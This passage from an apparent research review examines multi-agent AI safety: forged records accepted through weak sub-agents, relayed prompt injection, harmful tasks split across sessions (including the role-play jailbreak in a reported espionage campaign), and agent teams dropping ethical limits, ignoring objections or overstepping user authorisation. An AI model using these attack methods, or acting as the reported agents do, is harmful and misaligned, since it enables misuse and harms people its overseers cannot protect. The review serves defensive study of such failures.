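The system often failed on facts that the reader alone had handled correctly, which would not be expected if the reader's mistakes simply passed through. Claude Code accepted the annotation on 20 facts, and Haiku alone had handled 15 of them correctly. The reader alone had also handled 24 of the 44 facts correctly in Codex, and 18 of the 75 with the stacked forgery. With the stacked forgery, the system and the reader both failed on 57 facts, about as many as would be expected if their failures were unrelated (136 × 75/180 ≈ 56.7).

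Chance may account for much of this. Across the study, repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time, so the reader might well fail on different facts at a second attempt. If its failures are largely random, a weak reader could set the system's failure rate without determining which facts the system gets wrong. The reader may also behave differently as a sub-agent. Alone, it has to choose between two names, but an orchestrator asks it to summarise the files, and its summary can pass on a forgery that it would have rejected if it had to choose.

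The reports show that the orchestrator is partly responsible for the failures. When Opus opened the stacked forgery, it noted the missing catalogue information in all 180 runs, while Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96. Opus accepted the false answer after 54 of the 84 reports that omitted the problem and after 21 of the 96 that mentioned it. If that second rate held for every report, about 39 of the 75 failures would remain even with a reader that always passed on the warning. This estimate is rough because the warnings weren't randomly assigned, and reports that mention them may differ in other ways. With the annotation, 16 of the 125 reports that omitted the warning led to harm, compared with 4 of the 55 that included it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

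Whether orchestrators accept a false report also depends on how it arrives. When the researchers sent the same report by two routes, orchestrators accepted it in 102 of 120 cases as the result of a tool call to a sub-agent, but in 18 of 39 cases as a message from a fellow agent. The orchestrators' ability cannot explain this difference, because the text was the same.

Which agent is weaker can depend on the attack. In a simulation without files to search, Opus 5 accepted a forged document in 91% of cases and GPT-5.6-sol in 100%, compared with 26% for Haiku. When another agent asserted the wrong answer without a document, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol never gave way, but Haiku did in 28% of cases. Across 18 models, those that best resisted bare assertions tended to be the most easily fooled by documents. A company that chooses its "strong" agent by general ability may therefore choose the one more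 vulnerable to the attack it faces.

Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation leaves an agent able to check but removes the occasion to do so. With the stacked forgery, Claude Code's orchestrator averaged 6.3 turns using tools when it worked alone and 3.2 when it delegated. But it would take fewer turns anyway if another agent did the searching, and in this experiment it had also lost the tools for checking. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. To test it, they propose keeping the delegation, forcing or forbidding one look at the original record, and seeing whether the harm changes, but they have not run this experiment.

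The closest evidence comes from a different task. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs in which one agent had correctly found that an action needed approval, but the note to the next agent weakened this requirement, for example by calling the missing approval a formality. Given such notes, the next agent chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full requirement cut this to zero. Prompting the agent to check for authorisation, with the notes unchanged, worked nearly as well, cutting it to 1.6%. However, the 85.2% partly reflects the study's design, because the agent was instructed to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it.

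### Requests that gain credibility on the way

In Wang and Mannby's experiments, the weak reader lets a falsehood through. A message may also become more persuasive because an agent has relayed it. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that malicious web pages and files could take control of several multi-agent systems and make them run an attacker's code, even when the individual agents resisted direct attacks. An agent that reads the hostile content reports back to the orchestrator, and the report no longer shows that the request came from an attacker. The orchestrator treats the report as coming from a trusted agent and acts on it.

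The security firm Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), and either side of the dispute could cite its description. The firm calls the attack a variant of prompt injection but also writes that "exploitation emerges from the interconnections". It adds that attacks succeed more often against more capable models, the opposite of what one would expect if the weakest model limited the system's security.

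*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting 18 models to install malicious software: a user's prompt, a document the model retrieved, and a request from another agent. The attack worked at least once on 17 models through the prompt, on 15 through the document and on all 18 through the other agent. The researchers conclude that models trust other agents too much. But 15 of the 18 also failed by both of the other routes, so the evidence that the relay had an extra effect comes from three models. A model counted as failing if the attack succeeded once in as many as 18 attempts, so the figures cannot show whether relayed requests succeed more often on the other 15. The agent that received the request also had the sole job of carrying out what the other agent asked, which may have made it more obedient whoever was asking.

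Labels can also make an agent seem more credible. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal, and varied the labels for the model behind each. When the labels correctly showed which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky agent's response in 25.9% of tasks. With the labels reversed, it did so in 74.6%. In the paper's examples, the set of sub-agents changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Even when another sub-agent gave good advice that contradicted the risky response, orchestrators acted on the risky response in 72% of cases on average.

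### Weak links without weak models

In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in the design of multi-agent systems. They gave harmful requests to a single agent and to five multi-agent architectures, all using GPT-4o, so no agent had a weaker model than another. On a set of tasks involving dangerous code, the single agent fully carried out 62.5%, while the multi-agent systems ranged from 24.5% to 83.7%.

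Some of the weaknesses were missing rules. In one architecture, the planner could refuse a harmful task, but the system had no rule for stopping, so it called the next agent anyway. In others, when one sub-agent refused a task, the orchestrator occasionally gave it to another. Sub-agents that received only small steps also lacked the context to determine what the steps were for, which matters most when someone deliberately splits up a harmful task.

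The same experiments show that adding agents can make a system safer. The single agent completed 46% of harmful tasks involving websites, while the four multi-agent architectures tested on those tasks completed between 16% and 34%. But a low completion rate can also mean that a system attempted harmful tasks and failed. On the dangerous coding tasks, the architecture that completed only 24.5% attempted another 40.7% and failed, compared with 9.9% for the single agent.

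When agents can refuse, a system can be safer than its weakest agent. When Arora and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a smaller Qwen model, the planner in one architecture stopped none of the tasks in a set of openly harmful requests, but the sub-agents stopped 82% of them. If every agent can halt the work and the system respects a refusal, one careful agent is enough to protect it. A weak reader does so much damage in Wang and Mannby's design because no other agent sees the evidence.

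Delegation can still increase harm when both agents use the same model. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave both roles to the same model and found that delegation raised the rate of harmful compliance for some models and lowered it for Claude. This result is closer to cases where a team loses ethical limits that its members keep individually.

### Does the failure reduce to the weak reader?

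In a mixed team, either of two models could serve as the single-agent control for the cause test. With the stacked forgery, the orchestrator alone makes only 1 harmful revision, compared with 75 for the full system, while the reader alone does worse than the system. The reader is the fairer control, since the reduction view requires only that *some* agent would show the flaw alone. By the cause test, then, most of the failure reduces to a single-agent vulnerability. The attack poisons the files an agent searches, which is as familiar an attack on single agents as prompt injection. It differs from prompt injection because the forged record contains no instruction.

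Attacks that depend on relaying are harder to classify. If an agent refuses a request it reads on a web page but obeys the same request when another agent passes it on, a control test in which the agent only reads the page will not show the failure. That counts against reduction by the cause test. A tester can still reproduce the failure with one agent and a scripted message, so reduction may do better on the prediction test.

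For the forged records, testing the orchestrator alone would have predicted almost no failures. Testing the reader would have predicted failure rates of 12%, 32% and 76% for the three cases in which both were measured, and the actual rates were 11%, 24% and 42%. The reader's rates are in the right order and never too low, but the last is far too high. For a better forecast, the tester would also send the orchestrator scripted false reports to estimate *a*. These would have to be tool results, because peer messages could make the orchestrator look much more sceptical than it will be in use.

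A tester also had good reason to try forged records. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that adding as few as 13 words to one popular web page could get an attacker's content cited in 38–51% of the reports that research agents wrote on a topic. We can therefore roughly predict the failure rate from single-agent tests, but not which facts the system will fail on.

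The forged-record failure clearly reduces to a single-agent vulnerability by the remedy test. Replacing the weak reader with the orchestrator's own model brought harmful revisions down to 0 or 1 in 180 without changing any connection. But the stronger model costs more to run, and Wang and Mannby note that cheaper models can cost a tenth as much. Making the verifier more suspicious may be a cheaper fix. In a test with 40 tasks for each defence, telling the verifier only that the files might be unreliable cut harmful revisions from 15 to 1, and having it make the sub-agent quote the original record cut them to 3. The difference between the two defences could be chance, and these figures don't show whether a suspicious verifier would also reject genuine corrections.

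Fixing the other weak links more often requires changing the system. Trail of Bits recommends tracking where each piece of information came from and blocking forbidden handoffs, using checks that do not depend on any model's judgement. The architecture that continued after its planner refused needs a rule that makes a refusal final. But a stronger reader or a better handoff is not enough to stop a forged correction without warning signs, because the orchestrators accepted it when they read it themselves. The company has to control who can write to the files, as it would with a single agent.

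## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Unlike an agent that believes a forged record, an agent asked for a harmless-looking part of a harmful task can contribute to harm without making a mistake. Suppose a temporary worker at the pharmacy wants to know which medicines a neighbour takes, and the company's staff assistant refuses to say. In one conversation the worker asks for the neighbour's latest order number, as a clerk tracing a parcel might. In another, the worker asks what that order contains, as a clerk packing it might. The two questions draw on the two lists from Spera's counterexample, and only the person who combines the answers learns which medicines the neighbour takes.

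*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a similar definition of such splitting, in which the requests together are enough to cause a harm but no single request is.

A model can judge only the text in its context. If that text is one harmless part of a harmful task, better judgement doesn't help. The honest packer and the prying worker send the same words, so a model that sees nothing else has to answer both or refuse both. In the conjunctive attacks on travel assistants, one agent received both halves of the attack, but here the parts may be combined only in the user's notes.

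### A strong model and a willing one

The idea predates most AI agents. *LLM Censorship* (2023) pointed out that one person can build a forbidden output from the permitted answers one model gives in independent conversations. It concluded that filters could not guarantee safety without severely limiting a model's usefulness, and recommended computer security methods such as access controls and user monitoring.

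Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied what an attacker gains from using two different models. They paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that usually accepts them but often lacks the skill to carry them out. The strong model did the difficult, innocent part of each task, and the weak model did the easy, malicious part. In one experiment, the goal of each of the 300 tasks was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. As controls, the researchers gave each model the whole task in one request, and also gave both parts of the split task to the same model.

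| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, task split | Paired with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, whether or not the researchers split the task. Splitting by itself did little for the weak models and made two of them worse, so the gains came from the strong model's contribution. The gains varied a good deal, and Mixtral's was only six points. In another experiment, on hacking scripts, splitting the task raised Claude 3 Haiku's success rate from 3.8% to 10.8% without help from another model. Jones and colleagues note that if all the models are copies of one, the case reduces to the misuse of an individual model.

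The strong model wrote sound code in answer to an ordinary question, so it had no flaw to repair. The flaw was in the weak model, which complied with a request to sabotage that code. Someone who thinks multi-agent failures reduce to single-agent ones can therefore still argue that one agent was faulty, as with the weak reader of forged records. A company can replace that reader, but nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

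### One model in three roles

Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, ran three agents on the same model. One turned a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, another answered them, and a third combined the answers. Across the six models tested and 520 harmful requests, this succeeded in 78–95% of cases, compared with 4–26% when the researchers made the requests directly.

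The agent that splits the request has to read it first, and the agent that combines the answers sees it too, so these figures don't show that the harm was invisible to every agent. Both agents could have refused, and their compliance is an ordinary jailbreak. Srivastav and Zhang say that a sufficiently aligned model might reject the final step. They did not run the same steps in a single conversation, so the effect of using separate agents is unknown. Their judge also counted any answer that addressed the request as a success, even one with warnings. The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, are now old.

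### Results on newer models

Newer models reliably refuse many harmful tasks when given them whole. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents on 253 harmful tasks, including data theft and financial crime. Six of the agents, including those built on GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88–96% of the whole tasks. When a program split the tasks and the researchers cleared the agent's conversation history between parts, the same six refused only 6–17%. They fully completed 43–68% of the split tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones. Each test used only one agent.

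Three filter models judged about 97% of the parts harmless. But the program also disguised some of the steps, which may account for part of the effect. The experiment also changed two things at once, by splitting the task and clearing the history.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) separated those two changes by giving nine models the same parts in a single prompt, in successive messages of one conversation, or in separate sessions. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half the items on a checklist for the finished attack. The average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts were further apart.

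Separation therefore doubled the success rate compared with when the model could see everything. Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase. The study covered only two harmful projects, phishing and a simple incendiary weapon, so the averages could be quite different for other harms.

More capable models may give more useful answers to the harmless-looking parts of a harmful task. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 600 harmful aims into five questions each, had various models answer them, and used one fixed model to combine the answers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models' answers tended to produce more dangerous results. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, but its answers were still among the more useful when combined.

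Liao and colleagues also prove a theorem about this. Let *k* be the number of questions, and let Δ measure how far a model's answers to harmless questions are from the pattern of answers in its training data. The probability that the model's combined answers are harmful then differs from the corresponding probability for answers drawn from that pattern by at most

√(*k*Δ/2).

As a model learns to answer harmless questions better, Δ shrinks, and the model's answers become as dangerous in combination as the answers it is learning to match. In practice the bound is weak, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so with five questions the bound is uninformative once Δ reaches 0.4. Δ adds up over a whole answer, so an average gap of 0.002 per word reaches 0.4 after 200 words.

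Seeing all the parts together does not guarantee safety either. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) reports that a coding agent refused an open request to introduce a vulnerability but introduced a closely related one when given a series of ordinary-looking programming tasks. Isak and Dressman cite success rates of 53–86% for this kind of attack and add that AI reviewers with access to the resulting code approved about a quarter of the vulnerable changes.

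### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group's software used Claude as an orchestrator that split each attack into technical tasks for Claude sub-agents, and each task looked legitimate in isolation. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

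Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), calls the campaign a clear example of safety failing to compose. Anthropic's account supports a more mixed reading, because the attackers used a jailbreak that could work on a single agent. The company writes that "the key was role-play": the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was testing defences.

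The cover story may have mattered more than the splitting. Professional testers look for weaknesses and try out passwords much as spies do, the main difference being whether the target has consented. A sub-agent that saw the entire plan could still have believed the attackers' claim of consent. Anthropic reports no comparison in which one agent received the whole task with the same story, so we don't know how much the splitting added. The sustained activity, which no single request would have revealed, eventually triggered detection.

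According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### Several agents or several contexts?

Defenders of reduction can argue that the number of agents is inessential, because one person can split a harmful task the same way across separate sessions with one model. Opponents can reply that this example supports their own view. If the harm arises only when outputs from separate contexts are combined, no test of a single context will find it, whether those contexts belong to one agent or ten.

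The reply is right about the structure of the problem but overstates how hard real attacks are to detect. In Isak and Dressman's tests, a detector that judged each session separately still caught 44.6% of the attacks, so many evidently included at least one part that looked suspicious. Their own detector, Magnet, caught 75%. It records which components of known attacks each user has obtained across all of their sessions, and raises an alarm when the user has enough of the components of any one attack.

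For copies of one model, the cause test favours reduction, because Kothamasu and colleagues obtained the harm from a lone agent working across several contexts. If the control agent has to do everything in one context, interaction between agents still isn't necessary, but separating the contexts makes success more likely. The result differs for pairs of different models. Claude 3 Opus was unwilling and Llama 2 70B lacked the skill, so neither achieved much alone, even with the task split.

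The prediction test also favours reduction, provided that the tester keeps and combines each agent's answers. For the mixed pairs, the tester would have to find out that the strong model writes good code and that the weak one will sabotage code on request. Checking whether a model writes good code is a test of usefulness, which a safety team might never think to run. The tester also has to guess how an attacker would divide the task. Magnet has the same limitation, since it detects only attacks that experts have broken down in advance. Single-agent tests can therefore show that a system is vulnerable to task splitting without revealing every harm someone could assemble.

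Fixing individual agents works when one of them is given the harmful goal. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examined a system in which an orchestrator gave small steps to a sub-agent that operated a computer. The orchestrator was the only effective defence, and it refused more often when it had to delegate larger steps. The orchestrator needs to refuse the goal itself, because softening the instructions may not be enough. Ying and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini orchestrators passed on openly harmful instructions in only 2% of tasks, yet their sub-agents fully carried out 37% and 29% of the tasks respectively.

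When only the user knows the goal, the remaining single-agent fix is to refuse the harmless parts too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a similar approach, in which classifiers intercept requests in a protected area of biology and send them to a less capable model, so some legitimate users get weaker answers. This resembles barring one capability from every agent in Spera's model. The tradeoff may be justified where misuse could be catastrophic, but a pharmacy can't stop its staff from asking about orders.

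In most areas, then, the remedy test counts against reduction, because someone has to examine several requests together. Magnet does this by tracking the user. Liao and colleagues propose searching earlier sessions for questions that could serve the same hidden aim, then judging them as a group. Both defences add a monitor without changing the agents. Such a monitor can fail if it cannot link related requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that one attacker with several accounts can produce the same traffic as unrelated customers, so no analysis of the requests can distinguish the two cases. The service then needs other evidence, such as verified identities.

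"Multi-context" is therefore a better name than "multi-agent" for most of these failures. It includes the pharmacy worker, who needs only two conversations with one assistant. It excludes a team whose orchestrator understands a harmful goal and pursues it anyway, because that orchestrator has failed to refuse. "Multi-model" is more accurate for the pairs that Jones and colleagues studied, which also depend on differences between the models.

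## Teams that drop ethical limits a single agent keeps

Dividing a task can weaken ethical limits even when nobody is trying to get around them. Suppose the pharmacy chain asks a team of agents for a plan to earn more from painkillers. One agent forecasts sales, another looks up competitors' prices, and a third writes the plan. An agent that did the whole job might notice that some of the most profitable customers are probably addicted. In the team, the forecaster works only on the numbers, and the writer sees only the forecast.

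*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The main experiments had no attacker, and each team consisted of copies of one model, so an injected instruction or a weaker member could not explain a difference.

### Twelve tasks and two scores

In ten of the tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a business plan. Each task is based on a case in which a US federal agency acted against a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. It reports that its most profitable borrowers, who extend their loans and pay late fees, often come from low-income households and certain minority communities. Other clients want to cut hospital costs, shrink a workforce or sell more painkillers. The agents have roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern.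 They email each other over several rounds, and a communications director writes the proposal.

In the other two tasks, the team writes software. One program recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tend to attract more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager orchestrates several coding agents, which approve one another's work.

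Every solution gets a business score and an ethics score. For the software, these are measured as total views and the share of false articles, or as the average cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases missed. For the proposals, language models give scores from 1 to 7 on two rubrics. The business rubric rewards specific, ambitious plans that address the client's own problem. The ethics rubric is adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, so it measures whether a model keeps to its developer's stated standards.

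The single-agent control was the same model doing the whole task alone. In the consultancy tasks, the researchers gave it a list of the team's roles and told it to simulate a deliberation among them before writing, which makes it less likely that role-play alone explains the results. In the software tasks, they allowed it more iterations because it had more to do.

### Results for Claude Opus 4.1

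Teams built on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap averaged 2.92 points. Single agents refused more often, and refusals earned nearly full marks for ethics, so Shen and colleagues also compared only the proposals that engaged with the client's request. The gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals account for only about a fifth of the original gap.

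The bank's request produced one of the largest differences. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. One team proposed to focus on postcodes where households earn less than $45,000, sell loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and prepare documents to defend the practice to regulators.

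Model graders might give higher scores to cautious language, so the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters were not told which proposals came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average rating was 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. The model graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so the gap was somewhat smaller with human raters but still present. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal.

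### Narrow tasks and ignored objections

In the transcripts, Shen and colleagues found two ways that teams dropped ethical limits. First, some agents had narrow sub-tasks. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned financial projections or web searches did their part without considering them. Second, if the description of a sub-task left out an ethical limit, the agent that received it tended to leave it out too.

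The other mechanism was that objections didn't reach the final product. Agents busy with their own sub-tasks ignored emails about ethics, then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. A single agent can leave the client without a plan by refusing, but when a member of the consultancy refused, the others worked around it. These teams had no rule that made a refusal final. Other agents objected only mildly, adding a caveat or a compliance document to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it.

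In the news task, one single agent multiplied each article's expected engagement by

1 − 0.7 × (risk of misinformation),

so a risky article needed far more appeal to reach the top. In the corresponding team, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another ranked articles by

0.7 × (misinformation score) + 0.3 × (confidence in that score).

The team's formula put the articles most likely to be false first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The formula would make sense for choosing articles to send to a fact-checker, so the agents may have misunderstood each other rather than been willing to mislead readers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that capability failures can cause alignment failures.

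### Limits that fade in handoffs

Other researchers have studied how limits are lost from one handoff to the next. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for when a safety limit that was explicit at the start stops affecting what the agents do. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes a common form, in which a summary keeps a fact but drops the phrase that restricted its use, such as "for the scheduler only".

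A team of agents can drift beyond the user's permission in the same way. *MasDrift* (2026) tests whether each action in a multi-agent system stays within the authority the user originally granted. For example, an agent may receive a payment that is ready to send and that every other agent has approved, but that the user never authorized.

A limit can also remain in a handoff note but be worded too weakly to stop the next agent, as Sun and colleagues found with approval requirements. When the note left the missing approval to whoever was responsible for it, the next agent took the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. Repeated summarising weakened the requirement in 97.2% of handoffs but led to the forbidden action in only 31.9%, so a test of the final action alone would miss much of the weakening.

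The size of the loss depends on the design. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) compared a single agent with an orchestrator that saw only its sub-agents' written reports, in cases governed by a bank's policy manual. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Signed but Not Safe* that, with one mid-sized Qwen model, the rate at which policy-relevant facts were lost or weakened rose from 0% with the single agent to 85% with the orchestrator.

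But a single agent can also lose an ethical limit. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a lone agent whose operator forbade it to roll back a live system. The agent respected the limit while the full instruction was in its context, but broke it after a degraded summary replaced the instruction. Limits lost this way are lost because of the move from one context to another, much as with harmful tasks split across separate sessions.

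### Does a better model close the gap?

If the reduction view is right, a model that behaves better alone should also make a safer team. Shen and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety as an agent. They fitted the equation

score = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × team + *β*₂ × new + *β*₃ × (team × new).

Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "new" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The constant *β*₀ is the score of a single agent using Opus 4.1, which in the consultancy analysis also varies by task. *β*₁ is the effect of using a team with Opus 4.1, and *β*₂ is the effect of the upgrade on a single agent. The interaction term, *β*₃, is how much more the upgrade changes a team's score than a single agent's. With Opus 4.5, the effect of using a team is *β*₁ + *β*₃.

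The interaction term bears directly on the dispute. If the upgrade improves teams and single agents equally, *β*₃ is zero and the gap remains. If it removes the gap, *β*₃ cancels *β*₁. The ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave these results:

| Task | Team effect, Opus 4.1 (*β*₁) | Upgrade effect, single agent (*β*₂) | Interaction (*β*₃) | Team effect, Opus 4.5 (*β*₁ + *β*₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
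| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

Teams behaved less ethically than single agents, but this gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, it did not shrink at all. Better single models may be able to close the gap without anyone redesigning the teams. But they may do so unreliably, since improvement in the single agent did not indicate whether the gap would shrink. The single agent improved most on the news task.

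The interaction term may partly reflect how little room single agents had to improve, rather than an effect of the upgrade on teamwork specifically. The upgrade raised the consultancy teams' scores by 0.504 (0.066 + 0.438). Single agents could not have gained as much, because they already scored 0.85 with the old model in the sample that people rated. A gap between teams and single agents can also persist while behaviour improves. In the news task, the team with the new model scored 0.071 higher than the single agent with the old model (0.213 − 0.142).

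### Newer models and larger gaps

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested five Claude models on the sepsis and news tasks. Their basic team had a project manager and eight coders, who could not message one another and did not review one another's work. The task description gave explicit targets that no program could meet at once. In the sepsis task, the target was to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 had sepsis, an agent that kept to the budget would leave at least half of them untreated.

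The table shows roughly how many percentage points lower the team scored on safety than the single agent. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis gap | News gap |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. These results favour the second reading, that better models close the gap, but not reliably. The teams and instructions differed between the two studies, so the results don't show that Opus 4.6 lost an ability Opus 4.5 had. Opus 4.1, which was in both studies, had a smaller sepsis gap here than in the earlier one. The gap seems to depend on the combination of model, task and team.

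Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the ten consultancy tasks. They confirmed the gap for Opus 4.1 and found some gaps for Opus 4.7, but smaller ones for the other models. Some of these comparisons may understate the difference because the researchers excluded runs that produced no proposal, including 124 of Sonnet 4.6's 150 single-agent runs in one condition.

### When nobody checks the whole program

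Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams built on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but said another agent should deal with it, or argued that it needed no fix.

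On average across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether a run included testing, discovery and an attempted fix, the difference fell to 4 points. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. In the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap.

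A coder that stays within its assigned module is not obviously defective. Developers train agents to follow specifications closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also cause harm. The problem is that the project manager divided up the program without making any agent responsible for the patients.

Several remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and various forms of peer review, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also failed to close the gap on the sepsis task. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with both changes caught 32 percentage points more cases than the basic team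 and slightly more than the default single agent. On the news task, the combination brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of its single-agent score.

### Other model families

Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap in the GPT models they tested, but that isn't necessarily reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics even when it worked alone, so its teams' scores had less room to fall. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams barely functioned. Because Anthropic's constitution is an odd standard for OpenAI's models, the researchers wrote a second rubric based on OpenAI's published specification. With that rubric, they found differences between single agents and teams in only some scenarios, including a 1.4-point difference on the bank's request.

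In the delegation experiment by Ying and colleagues, GPT-5 fully carried out 22% of 49 openly harmful tasks alone and 37% when it delegated to a copy of itself. The rate rose from 31% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 20% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of DeepSeek's increase came from pressure to perform, which only the delegating agent faced. Without that pressure, the GPT-5 pair still carried out 41% of the tasks and the DeepSeek pair 47%. GPT-5's original increase was only seven tasks, but it is enough to show that Shen and colleagues' finding of no gap on their tasks does not hold for GPT models in general.

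Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic scenarios exist in which a single agent keeps to its developer's standards and a team of agents running the same model does not. They acknowledge that they covered only two kinds of work, that enforcement actions are an imperfect guide to wrongdoing, and that other teams might behave better than single agents. An earlier workshop version had a stronger title, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and its abstract reported the pattern "across all settings". The later title replaces "are" with "can be", which fits the evidence better.

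### Is the missing limit a single-agent flaw?

The cause test counts against reduction for Opus 4.1, and on some tasks for newer Claude models, because a single agent given the whole task usually kept ethical limits that a team of the same model dropped. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports a similar contrast in a small independent experiment, where a team drifted into a false account of events but a single agent in the same scenario did not.

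The comparison does not fully meet the cause test, which requires the single agent and the team to have equal budgets. Shen and colleagues note that their software teams tried a wider range of approaches than single agents did. If one agent wrote many solutions and kept the one with the best business score, it might also end up with a more harmful solution. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Srinivasan and colleagues report such a control. The cause test favours reduction more for limits lost in summaries, since a single agent can also lose them when its own context is shortened.

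Ordinary single-agent tests clearly fail the prediction test. A company could not have predicted from the single-agent scores alone that Mythos Preview's team would miss far more sepsis cases than a single agent but recommend only slightly more misinformation. Scripted tests of one agent might do better. Sun and colleagues exposed the danger of weakened handoffs by sending fixed notes to one agent. A tester could similarly give a coder one module of a nearly finished sepsis program, plant a serious fault elsewhere in the program, and see whether the coder tests the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues did not try this.

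A poorly chosen script could give false reassurance, however. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) placed one agent among simulated colleagues and measured how often it still answered correctly. On one set of problems, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when it was told of an auditor, even though the auditor had endorsed nothing. Claude's accuracy did not fall as the number of colleagues grew. Yet in real teams, Claude models left the finished program untested and faults unrepaired. Simulated colleagues evidently don't reproduce what happens when agents divide up the work.

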